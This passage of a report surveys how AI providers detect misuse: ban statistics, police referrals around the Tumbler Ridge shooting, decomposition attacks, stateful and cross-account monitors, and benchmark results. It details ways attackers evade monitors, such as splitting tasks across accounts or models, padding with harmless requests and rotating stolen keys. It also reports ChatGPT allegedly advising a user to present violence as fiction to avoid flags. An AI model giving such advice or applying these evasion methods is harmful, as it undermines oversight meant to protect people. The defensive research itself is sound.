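Anthropic can also warn, suspend or ban users, and it publishes counts of its bans and appeals. The table combines figures from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,500 | 42,000 |
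| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 4% | 11% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.37% |

The true share of mistaken bans in 2026 could lie anywhere in a wide range. The 0.37% figure is probably too low, because only 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and some people with a good case surely gave up or opened another account. The 11% rate among appeals is probably too high for bans overall, since someone who did nothing wrong is presumably more likely to appeal than a spammer with many accounts. Anthropic bans people for repeated violations of its usage policy, but also for opening an account from a country it doesn't serve, so the total is a poor measure of how often its classifiers catch dangerous requests.

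Providers handle child sexual abuse material separately and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit that passes reports to the police. Anthropic sent it 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. About five in six came from hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. A match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the base rate matters much less than it does for a classifier judging a new image. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the same six months. The totals also depend on how many people use each service and how many images they upload, so the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT's users offend more often.

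### Referral to the police

Threats of violence can't be detected by matching fingerprints, so someone has to judge whether a person means what they type. OpenAI notifies the police when its staff conclude that a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. It made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of the year, so OpenAI may now be volunteering conversations to the authorities more often than they ask for them.

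As Rijo points out, OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to an arrest. Without data on outcomes, nobody outside the company can estimate the precision of the referrals. Individual cases show only that some referrals have consequences. *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, an article on the Ukrainian site bzh.life that cites the German newspaper Bild, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT in detail how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company alerted the FBI, which told investigators in Florida. A court gave him eight years' probation and forbade him to contact her or own a gun.

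A case in Brazil is less settled. Rijo recounts a news report about a farmer who allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and now wears an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and alleges that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

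Anthropic also reports people to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026), a commentator on chatbot failures, counts two voluntary reports within six weeks, one of them about a user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. According to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*, she shot her mother and stepbrother at home and then killed a teaching assistant and five children at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

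In a letter to Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed the account for violations and a possible referral, and banned it. They did not find "credible and imminent planning".

What happened inside OpenAI is less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* repeats a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that over several days the suspect had described gun violence. According to the report, about a dozen employees debated her account, and some urged their leaders to alert the police. Bond's (2026) *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* covers suits alleging that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies.

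The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found her second account only after her name became public. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* relays a report by the magazine Mother Jones that she had discussed attacking a well-known mall on the first account, and that on the second ChatGPT advised her to avoid further flags by presenting violence as fiction. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the article. If the article is accurate, a lower referral threshold alone would not have fixed the monitoring failure on the second account.

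One argument for a lower threshold for reporting users to the police is that the police could have investigated further than OpenAI's reviewers, who had only Van Rootselaar's conversations. The police already knew her from mental health calls, and they could have checked the conversations against their own records and asked whether she had access to guns. The gaming company Roblox had also banned her. Another argument is that a ban alone sends a potentially dangerous person away without anyone following up.

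The word "imminent" is another problem, because people who plan violence needn't tell a chatbot the date, and a test that requires one will miss many of them. In this case the attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was about to happen.

CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that, soon after the shooting, OpenAI explained its caution by saying that unannounced police visits can distress people and that referrals raise privacy issues. These harms are large when attackers are rare. Suppose that, of 10,000 users whose violent messages reach reviewers, ten would go on to attack someone. If the reviewers correctly flagged eight of the ten and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the police would receive the names of about 500 people who would never have hurt anyone, or about 60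 for each attacker correctly identified. People who fear such a visit might also stop describing violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) argues that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police, but also objects to a private threshold that outsiders cannot examine. Bruno adds that one report might not have prevented the attack under discussion.

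Many people would accept 60 unnecessary visits to stop one mass shooting, if the visits worked. The base-rate objection is also much stronger against reporting automatic flags than against reporting a case like this one, where the flag had held up under human review and several reviewers were worried. Based on the public record, a referral looks justified. It is harder to say how far to lower the threshold for everyone else without knowing what the police find when they follow up.

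OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. She dated the looser criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI probably adopted them before the shooting but apparently did not apply them to accounts it had already banned. According to a government statement in Narcity, the company has since reviewed past cases and opened a direct channel to the Canadian police. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

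Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful outputs and to have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. As Bruno describes them, these protocols would interrupt a conversation and direct the user to human help, which is different from a duty to call the police. One safety advocate quoted in paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness would depend on the details. The bill was still before Parliament at the end of September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

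The bill could apply to many chatbots besides ChatGPT. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* explains that it covers public chatbots "capable of" simulating a sustained human-like relationship, whether or not anyone designed them for that. A Canadian bank's customer assistant might qualify, but a tool for its staff probably would not.

British Columbia has gone further than the federal government. It sued OpenAI in California on September 21, alleging that the company should have alerted the police. The province's attorney general also wants changes to the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted by CityNews, thinks existing offences and Bill C-34 would be enough.

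OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country.

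## Detecting harm spread over many messages

A detector that judges one prompt or answer at a time can miss a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to burn down a house for the insurance money and asks a model why circuits overload, what makes old wiring dangerous and how cables heat up. A landlord or an apprentice electrician might ask the same questions, and a model should normally answer them.

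Two other kinds of attack also take many messages, but they leave more for a detector to find.

| Pattern | What each message asks for | What can give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition attack | A different, harmless-looking piece of the task | The pieces, seen together |
| Long jailbreak conversation | Something slightly closer to the forbidden content each time | The late messages and answers, which are harmful in themselves |
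| Many rewordings of one request | The same forbidden thing in different words | Any single attempt that a detector recognises, or the similarity between attempts |

A check on single answers can still stop a long jailbreak conversation, because the conversation has to end with the forbidden text. Someone who rewords a forbidden request fifty times gives the detector fifty chances to catch it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful task into smaller requests, needs no jailbreak if the model never connects those requests.

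### Combining harmless answers

The pieces need not all go to the same model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed this early on, using models that are now old. The researchers tried to get useful programs that contained a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus refused to write them, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone could download, rarely managed to. When the researchers instead asked Claude for a secure program and had Llama add the hole, they succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, against about 3% or less for either model alone, even when that model did both steps. GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large.

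In an attack like this, Claude's provider would see only a request for secure code, which nobody would want the model to refuse. The harmful step would happen on a model the attacker could run privately, so even a complete history of the traffic at Claude's endpoint would not contain it.

Newer models have the same weakness when one model receives all the pieces. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces 253 harmful office tasks, such as falsifying an audit log or an invoice, set in a test environment with a database, file storage and a chat system. The researchers gave each task to seven agents, first as one request and then as about six smaller ones, clearing the conversation after each piece. Six of the agents, including those running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88 to 96% of the whole tasks but refused a piece of only 6 to 17% of the split tasks.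 They fully completed 43 to 68% of the split tasks, compared with 3% or less of the whole ones. The researchers designed the pieces to look harmless, and three guard models labelled about 97% of them harmless.

Attackers have used the method outside the laboratory. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets. Their software divided the work into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

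### Why history helps

A short calculation shows how messages that prove almost nothing separately can add up. Suppose the odds that a user is an attacker are 1 to 100,000, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an ordinary user to send each of the messages in question. Every such message then doubles the odds. After n independent messages,

odds = 2ⁿ / 100,000

and the probability that the user is an attacker is odds / (1 + odds).

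| Messages from one account | Odds of an attacker | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 100,000 | 0.002% |
| 4 | 16 to 100,000 | 0.016% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 100,000 | 1% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 100,000 | 25% |
| 17 | 131,072 to 100,000 | 57% |

After one message, the user is almost certainly innocent. After seventeen, the user is slightly more likely than not to be an attacker, although 43% of the people who send such a series would still be innocent. A provider that bans users once the probability that they are attackers exceeds 20% would close this account at the fifteenth message.

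The effect disappears if the attacker splits the 17 messages as evenly as possible among five accounts that the provider cannot link. No account then sends more than four messages, so none has a probability above 0.016%.

Harmless messages can lower the estimated probability that a user is an attacker. Suppose an attacker is only 0.9 times as likely as an ordinary user to ask for a pasta recipe. Mixing 17 such requests with the 17 suspicious messages multiplies the odds by 0.9¹⁷, or about 0.17, and lowers the probability from 57% to 18%.

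Real messages are seldom independent. An apprentice locksmith who asks one question about locks will probably ask several more, so the tenth question adds much less evidence than the first. A monitor that doubled the odds of harmful intent with each question would soon wrongly flag the apprentice. How much each new message should count is hard to work out, so in practice monitors mostly rely on a language model or a trained classifier to judge it.

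### Monitors that keep state

A stateful monitor keeps earlier messages, or a summary or score based on them, and uses them to judge each new message. A simple version gives a language model the whole conversation each time someone adds a message.

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each message processes much more text than one that reads each message once. In a conversation of 30 messages with 200 tokens each, the first processes 93,000 tokens and the second 6,000. Rereading also requires storing the history, which may not be allowed under zero data retention.

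Chen and colleagues tested a cheap monitor of this kind in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, contains 4,641 goals split into smaller requests. The part about agents has 582 harmful goals, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless goals. The monitor reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and stops the conversation if the estimate passes a threshold. Ten models were tested as monitors. According to Pramod and colleagues' summary of the main result, a small model did better than reasoning models at a fraction of the cost if its prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Inserting random harmless tasks among the harmful requests made the attacks harder to recognise.

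Pramod and colleagues reran these prompts on newer models, with less clear-cut results. On Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, the plain prompt detected 94% of harmful conversations with a false-positive rate of no more than 10%. The prompts with worked examples gave the highest possible score to 10 to 31% of harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep the false-positive rate within 10%. Step-by-step reasoning improved the results slightly but used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens. On another model, Qwen3.6, it used 38 to 113 times as many and made the results slightly worse.

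They also tried inserting harmless requests, with a 50% chance of one appearing between any two consecutive harmful requests. On Gemma, every monitor's recall fell by one to five percentage points. The loss was small, but the attack was also fairly mild, because it used fewer harmless requests than harmful ones.

### Judging the conversation or the agent's actions

A monitor for agents has to deal with prompt injection as well as decomposition. The harmful instructions come from the user in the second case and from material the agent reads in the first. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately. Pramod and colleagues put both into one collection of about 6,200 traces, written in the same format:

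- *Decomposition*: 1,165 traces built from the agent part of DecomposedHarm, half of them harmful, and 582 harmful ones with harmless requests inserted.
- *Refusals*: 1,644 copies of harmful traces that end with the agent refusing to go on.
- *Prompt injection*: 2,828 traces built from AgentDojo, an existing test in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The agent obeys the injected instruction in 1,881 of them and ignores it in 947.

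The users' requests and the beginnings of the injection traces came from the original datasets. Gemma 4 wrote nearly everything else, including the results of tools that were never run.

The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations, 14 with written prompts and three based on guard models. The prompted monitors gave suspicion scores, which the researchers put on a scale from 1 to 10. A trace's overall score was the highest score that any of its messages received.

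The researchers compared monitors using the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trace scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three harmful traces score 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless ones score 5 and 2. The harmful trace scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of about 0.5.

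The table gives the results for five of the monitors on Gemma 4.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, decomposition | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| The whole conversation so far | The overall intention of the tasks | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.99 |
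| Quotes that another model call picks from the conversation | How suspicious the agent is | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| User requests and tool results only (one of Chen and colleagues' prompts) | The overall intention of the tasks | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The monitors that judged the content of the conversation did little better than guessing on prompt injection because every injection trace contains a malicious instruction, including the harmless traces in which the agent ignores it. In the bank example, the fraudster's shop name, which hides an instruction to give customers a false phone number, might appear in a list of card transactions. If the assistant ignores the instruction and answers the customer's question, nothing has gone wrong, but a monitor asked whether the conversation contains malicious intentions will still give the conversation a high score. On Gemma, the whole-conversation monitor gave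 the top score to 63% of the harmless injection traces. A bank's security team might want to know about an attempted injection, but it would not want the monitor to cut off the customer's answer because of it.

A more controlled comparison supports this explanation. The researchers took one of Chen and colleagues' prompts, gave the monitor the agent's messages as well, and asked it about the agent's latest action instead of the user's intention. The AUC on prompt injection rose from 0.51 to 0.85 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.99 on Qwen3.6.

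Guard models scored in between. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.91 on decomposition and 0.80 on injection, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.90 and 0.63. Their lists of forbidden content have no category for an assistant that follows instructions from someone other than its user. Giving Llama Guard the benchmark's list of policies did not improve its injection score.

Reading the whole conversation, rather than only the agent's current message, helped detect decomposition on all nine models for which the researchers could make the comparison. It raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.09. The gain is modest because the current message alone already gave an AUC of around 0.9. A user's request to "log in with the details in the file" may look harmless, but the agent's tool call shows whose password it is using. So in many of these traces, a single action probably looked bad even without the history. History might matter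 more when the pieces are disguised as carefully as those of Kothamasu and colleagues.

The monitor can be a small model, at least for decomposition. Both whole-conversation monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 there when run on a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters. On injection, the AUC of the version that judged actions fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion.

### When the first flag comes

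AUC doesn't measure timing, so a monitor that flags a theft after the agent has emailed the stolen files gets the same credit as one that flags it in time to stop the email. Pramod and colleagues therefore marked a harm window in each harmful trace. The window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

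In one 72-message decomposition trace, a user leads an agent through stealing a company's financial data, one small request at a time.

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here would be |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Saves a draft of a deceptive email to the company's staff | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email | In the window (its first message) |
| 51 | Logs in with a stolen password | In the window |
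| 68 | Sends the financial data to the attacker | In the window (its last message) |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

This window is unusually long. The median was ten messages for decomposition and two for injection, where the agent obeys the instruction almost as soon as it reads it.

The next table shows the decomposition results on Gemma. For the first two columns of figures, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result without flagging more than 10% of harmless traces. For the last column, they chose the threshold beforehand using a separate set of harmless traces, which is closer to what a company would have to do.

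| Monitor | Harmful traces flagged at any time | First flag in the window, best threshold | First flag in the window, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current action, without history | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Intention of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Current action, with history | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Selected quotes | 93% | 50% | 38% |

None of Gemma's monitors put its first flag inside the window in more than half of cases. Qwen3.6's best result was slightly higher, at 54%, or 56% on traces without inserted requests. On prompt injection, the monitor that judged current actions with history succeeded in 95% of cases on Gemma.

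Nearly all the misplaced flags on decomposition were early, and many were reasonable. The researchers examined 21 and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking up a target, which their labelling rules did not count as harm. Two more were on steps that were already harmful, so the label had been placed too late. The remaining flag had no good reason.

The whole-conversation monitor also scored low partly because it often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent acted on it, and the window can start only at a message from the agent. Counting only the monitor's flags on the agent's messages raised its score from 17% to 41%.

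Whether an early flag is a failure depends on what the company does with it. If the flag stops the agent during preparation for a real attack, it prevents the harm just as well as a later flag would. Deciding whether to ban the user is harder, because at message 14 the reviewer's evidence is one unsent draft. The window results therefore understate how many attacks the monitors could have prevented, but they show that a first flag often comes before there is much evidence to justify a penalty.

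### Requests the agent refused

The refusal traces test whether a monitor detects that the harm did not happen. Each is a copy of a harmful trace up to some point, followed by a short message in which the agent declines to continue. In 548 of them, the agent refuses at the first harmful step, so none of its actions are labeled harmful.

The monitor that judged the whole conversation flagged 95% of these on Gemma, and between 82% and 99% across nine models. The refusal itself triggered the flags. A typical refusal includes a statement that the requests appear to be part of a fraud, and a monitor prompted to assess the intention behind the tasks treats this as confirmation. On most models, the monitor gave the refusal message a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10.

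Monitors that judged the agent's actions hardly ever flagged the refusal itself, but on most models they still flagged 28 to 48% of refused traces because of earlier steps. A refused trace is identical to its harmful original until the agent declines, so a monitor that flags the preparation in one also flags it in the other.

Pramod and colleagues count all of these as false positives because a flag could not have prevented anything. They accept that the request itself is grounds for suspicion, but object that such flags take up review time meant for attacks that are succeeding. This makes sense for a monitor meant to stop the agent. A provider looking for dangerous users might disagree, since the person did try to get help with a crime and may try again elsewhere.

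### What the benchmark leaves unproved

The same model wrote the agent's messages and made up its tool results, and in the decomposition traces it could see the harmful goal as it wrote. It might therefore have left clues that real conversations lack. To check, the researchers regenerated 50 harmful traces without showing the model the goal. One monitor's AUC after eight messages hardly changed (0.885 with the goal shown, 0.881 without). This makes clues from seeing the goal less likely but does not rule out other kinds.

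The start of the window is also uncertain in the decomposition traces. Claude Opus 5 decided which message was the first harmful one in nearly all of them, and no person labelled them independently. When a model from OpenAI labelled 40 of the same traces, it chose the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful.

The traces are also fixed, so they contain no attacker who reacts to the monitor. In a small trial, Gemma 4, which had written the traces, reworded some that a monitor had caught, and at most 5 of 40 then escaped detection. But Gemma 4 could not change the agent's actions, whereas a real attacker could. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks in which the agent itself is the adversary and plans its actions to avoid detection. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor running Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of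 these attacks in all ten attempts.

The 10% limit on false alarms is very generous, since almost every flag would be false on a service where attacks are rare. The researchers chose 10% because it was the lowest common limit at which most of their monitors had a usable threshold. At 2%, five of the six main results on Gemma had no usable threshold because too many harmless traces shared the highest scores. The benchmark is good evidence that a monitor should judge what the agent does, but it does not show that any of these monitors could run on a busy endpoint.

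### History from several accounts

All these monitors read one conversation at a time, so they have very little history when an attacker opens a new account for each piece of an attack. Brown and colleagues built such an attack to measure the effect. A supervising model passed small pieces of hard hacking exercises to GPT-5.2 agents, describing each piece as ordinary engineering. The supervising model could solve none of the exercises alone, but together they solved 37 to 40%. A monitor that caught essentially every attack split up within one conversation caught only about 20% of these attacks.

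Their own monitor looks for related requests across all accounts:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. Software converts the request into an embedding and groups it with requests of similar meaning, whoever sent them.
3. If a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, or a single request scores high enough, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the new one.

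Only the third step is slow, and about 99% of requests passed with almost no extra delay. With ten harmless conversations per attack conversation, the system caught 81 to 87% of attacks and wrongly blocked something in 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations per attack conversation, the system caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Attacks may well be far rarer in real traffic, and the researchers report that the system's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

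Six people then spent two months trying to get past the system. They found that describing the pieces in different vocabulary could scatter them among several groups and delay the review, so the researchers changed the monitor to search neighbouring groups too. The monitor was also good at catching reworded jailbreaks, because people reused versions of the same attack under new accounts.

TwinGate uses no account information. Its developers trained a small model to give similar embeddings to pieces of the same harmful goal, even if one piece is about wiring and another about fertiliser. The system can then apply its verdict on earlier requests to a new request that matches them. A second model, which was not trained further, measures similarity of topic so that the system does not mistake harmless users with a shared interest for people working together on a harmful goal. In tests on goals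 that were not in its training data, the system caught more than 76% of the harmful goals and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

That result depends on harmless requests looking different from the pieces of an attack. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied the case where ordinary users ask for the same pieces and attackers can keep retrying under identities the provider cannot link. They proved that no monitor working from the requests alone can then both stop the attacks reliably and avoid blocking many harmless requests. Every defence they tested under those conditions, including TwinGate, failed to do one or the other.

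## Detecting unusual accounts and coordinated use

Even when the text of requests does not link an attacker's accounts, a provider can compare how much the accounts send, when and from where they send it, and who pays. Software for this usually looks for anomalies, which are departures from a stated baseline. The baseline might be an account's own traffic over the past month or the traffic of similar accounts on the same day, and whether an account counts as unusual depends on which one is used.

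### Anomaly and abuse

Suppose the bank's assistant normally sends 40,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual day-to-day variation) of 3,000. On the day the bank launches a new credit card, customers' questions triple the total to 120,000, about 27 standard deviations above the baseline. This would set off any volume alarm, although nothing is wrong.

Suppose a fraudster uses an ordinary chatbot account to polish twelve emails a day, each politely asking the recipient to confirm a delivery address. Similar accounts average ten requests a day, with a standard deviation of six. The fraudster's volume is a third of a standard deviation above that average, so no sensible volume alarm would flag the account.

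| | Close to the baseline | Far from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A customer asks why a shop refused her card | A product launch triples the bank's traffic |
| Harmful | A careful fraudster sends twelve ordinary-looking requests a day | A thief runs a stolen key at full speed overnight |

An anomaly is a reason to find out more, and a phone call to the bank might be enough. A provider that treated every anomaly as abuse would cut the bank off on its busiest day. The 120,000 requests may also be normal when compared with a better baseline, such as the bank's previous card launch.

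Baselines that update themselves have the opposite weakness, because they can miss gradual growth. If an account's traffic grows by 5% a week, it triples in about 23 weeks but is never more than about 13% above its average for the previous four weeks.

### Signals that link accounts

Someone who runs hundreds of accounts can keep each one's activity close to the baseline. The provider then has to find something the accounts share, but each kind of evidence can miss an attacker or implicate innocent people.

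| Signal | What it can reveal | How an attacker avoids it | Who else it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | One account far busier than its peers, or many with nearly equal totals | Spreads the work over more accounts | Large customers |
| Timing | Accounts that start together or take turns | Ties each program to one account | A company that shares work among its own keys |
| Payment details | Several accounts paid for with one card | Uses virtual or stolen cards | Teams that share a company card |
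| Network addresses | Accounts behind one connection | Routes traffic through other people's home connections | Offices, universities, users of the same VPN |
| Prompt templates | Accounts that send the same fixed text | Has a model reword the text | Everyone who uses the same app or copied the same prompt |
| End-user identifiers | Which of a deployer's customers sent a request | Opens a new account with the deployer | Family members who share a login |

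An attacker can evade several of these signals and still be caught by another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba. The accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. But Alibaba's software put the same prompt into every request, and according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), Anthropic used that prompt to link the accounts.

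Volume per account differed widely between two of the report's cases. Alibaba's traffic peaked at roughly 800 exchanges per account per day, which is a lot for one person. Moonshot, another Chinese company, sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day, which is too few for any one account to stand out by volume.

Stolen keys make an account's history harder to use for detection. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist whose software rotated among stolen keys so that the attack traffic blended with the owners' traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that two well-known detectors, PRADA and SEAT, assume that an account is either entirely legitimate or contains a complete attack. That assumption fails when an owner and a thief share an account.

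All requests from a bank's customers reach the provider under the bank's single account, so the provider can't tell the customers apart. To help with this, the bank can attach an end-user identifier to each request, which is a code that stands for the customer without naming her. If 40 flagged requests have the same code, the provider can ask the bank to deal with that customer instead of suspending the whole assistant. This works only if the bank sends the codes and keeps each customer's code the same over time. A dishonest reseller can invent a new code for every request, and the same person will have different codes at two deployers.

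### Accounts that take turns

Much of the research on linking accounts concerns distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Providers object when a competitor covertly distils their models, usually through large numbers of fake accounts.

Software that uses many accounts needs a rule for choosing which account sends the next request, and that rule affects the timing. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, measures the effect with a ratio:

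R = Var(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₘ) / (Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + … + Var(Xₘ))

Here Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress at a given moment, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The ratio is about 1 for unrelated accounts, less than 1 for accounts that take turns, and more than 1 for accounts that are busy at the same moments.

Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program sends a new request as soon as it receives an answer to the last one. Each account is then busy a fifth of the time, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 40 variances add up to 6.4. But exactly eight accounts are busy at any moment, so the variance of the total is zero, which makes R zero too. If 40 unrelated people were each busy a fifth of the time, the total would also average eight, but it would mostly vary between 3 and 13.

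The method works best when the provider knows some of a campaign's accounts. Given a fifth of them, it ranked the rest within 20 minutes with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 (1 is a perfect ranking) for several kinds of dispatching rule. Khilar tested this among 742 keys on a working test system and among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts in the records of a commercial model service. In those records, the method also found two real groups of 46 and 56 accounts that looked like relays. It failed to find planted campaigns in the same records when it had no known accounts to start from.

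Adding random delays of up to 30 seconds did not hide software that rotated through its accounts, but tying each program permanently to one account did. This does not reduce an attacker's throughput if the provider's usage limits are loose, but it cut throughput to 55–61% where the limits were tight.

The larger difficulty is that timing can show that accounts share software, but not that they are misusing the model. Khilar's tests included a simulated company that spread its own work over ten keys, and its timing looked just like a campaign's, so the provider needs other evidence of misuse.

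### Accounts that ask similar questions

Khilar's study of query monitoring tested whether a provider could detect a distillation campaign from the queries alone, when payment and network details don't reveal it. The study used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and treated each network address as an account. It replaced some ordinary accounts with fifty attacking ones, each of which sent about as many queries as a typical user.

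The best detector works on a week of traffic at a time:

1. It turns every query into an embedding.
2. For each account, it calculates how the queries differ from the previous month's ordinary traffic, and in which direction.
3. It scales all the accounts to the same size, so that only the directions matter.
4. It finds the group of accounts whose directions agree most, and compares that group's score with the scores of the top groups in past weeks.

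The third step works even if an attacker mixes natural prompts into each account, because the mixing shrinks the account's departure from normal but doesn't change its direction.

The table gives the results for 17 weeks that played no part in the detector's design.

| What the accounts sent | Share of weeks in which the detector fired |
|---|---|
| Maths questions from a public dataset | 100% |
| The same questions, mixed half and half with real users' prompts | 57% |
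| Real users' prompts, chosen to include more maths | 4% |
| Real users' prompts, chosen at random | 0% |
| A harmless test of the model's maths, run from ten accounts | 100% |
| Ordinary traffic only | 1.9% |

In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately caught the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks, so looking at groups helps. But the group detector flagged a customer testing the model as reliably as it flagged distillation. It detects groups of accounts that have turned to the same topic, which also happens when students in a class have a homework deadline.

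Khilar shows why even a better test of the queries couldn't fully solve this problem. Suppose a harmless group that looks exactly like the campaign appears in one week out of five, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most one week out of 100. A test that catches the campaign with probability p is equally likely to flag the harmless group, so false alarms occur in at least p/5 of weeks. Since p/5 can't exceed 1/100, the test has at most a 5% chance of catching the campaign. Relays like Moonshot's come close to this situation because they forward real users' questions.

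The attackers also made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in these tests. Fifty attacking accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%, and Khilar found no usable detector at shares of 2.5% or below. An attacker who increased traffic slowly while the detector was still learning normal weekly patterns cut the detector's success from 98% to 32%.

The evidence is more useful when combined. When the detector started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might get from payment records, it identified 96–100% of the campaign's accounts. However, this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and could set an ideal threshold.

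### Clustering conversations to find misuse nobody predicted

Every detector so far needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. A provider can instead sort a large sample of conversations by subject and see what turns up. Anthropic's system for this is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in detail:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of, for example, what the user wanted. It has instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. Software also records simple facts such as the number of turns.
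2. Software turns each summary into an embedding and sorts the embeddings into clusters. It uses k-means, which picks k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats.
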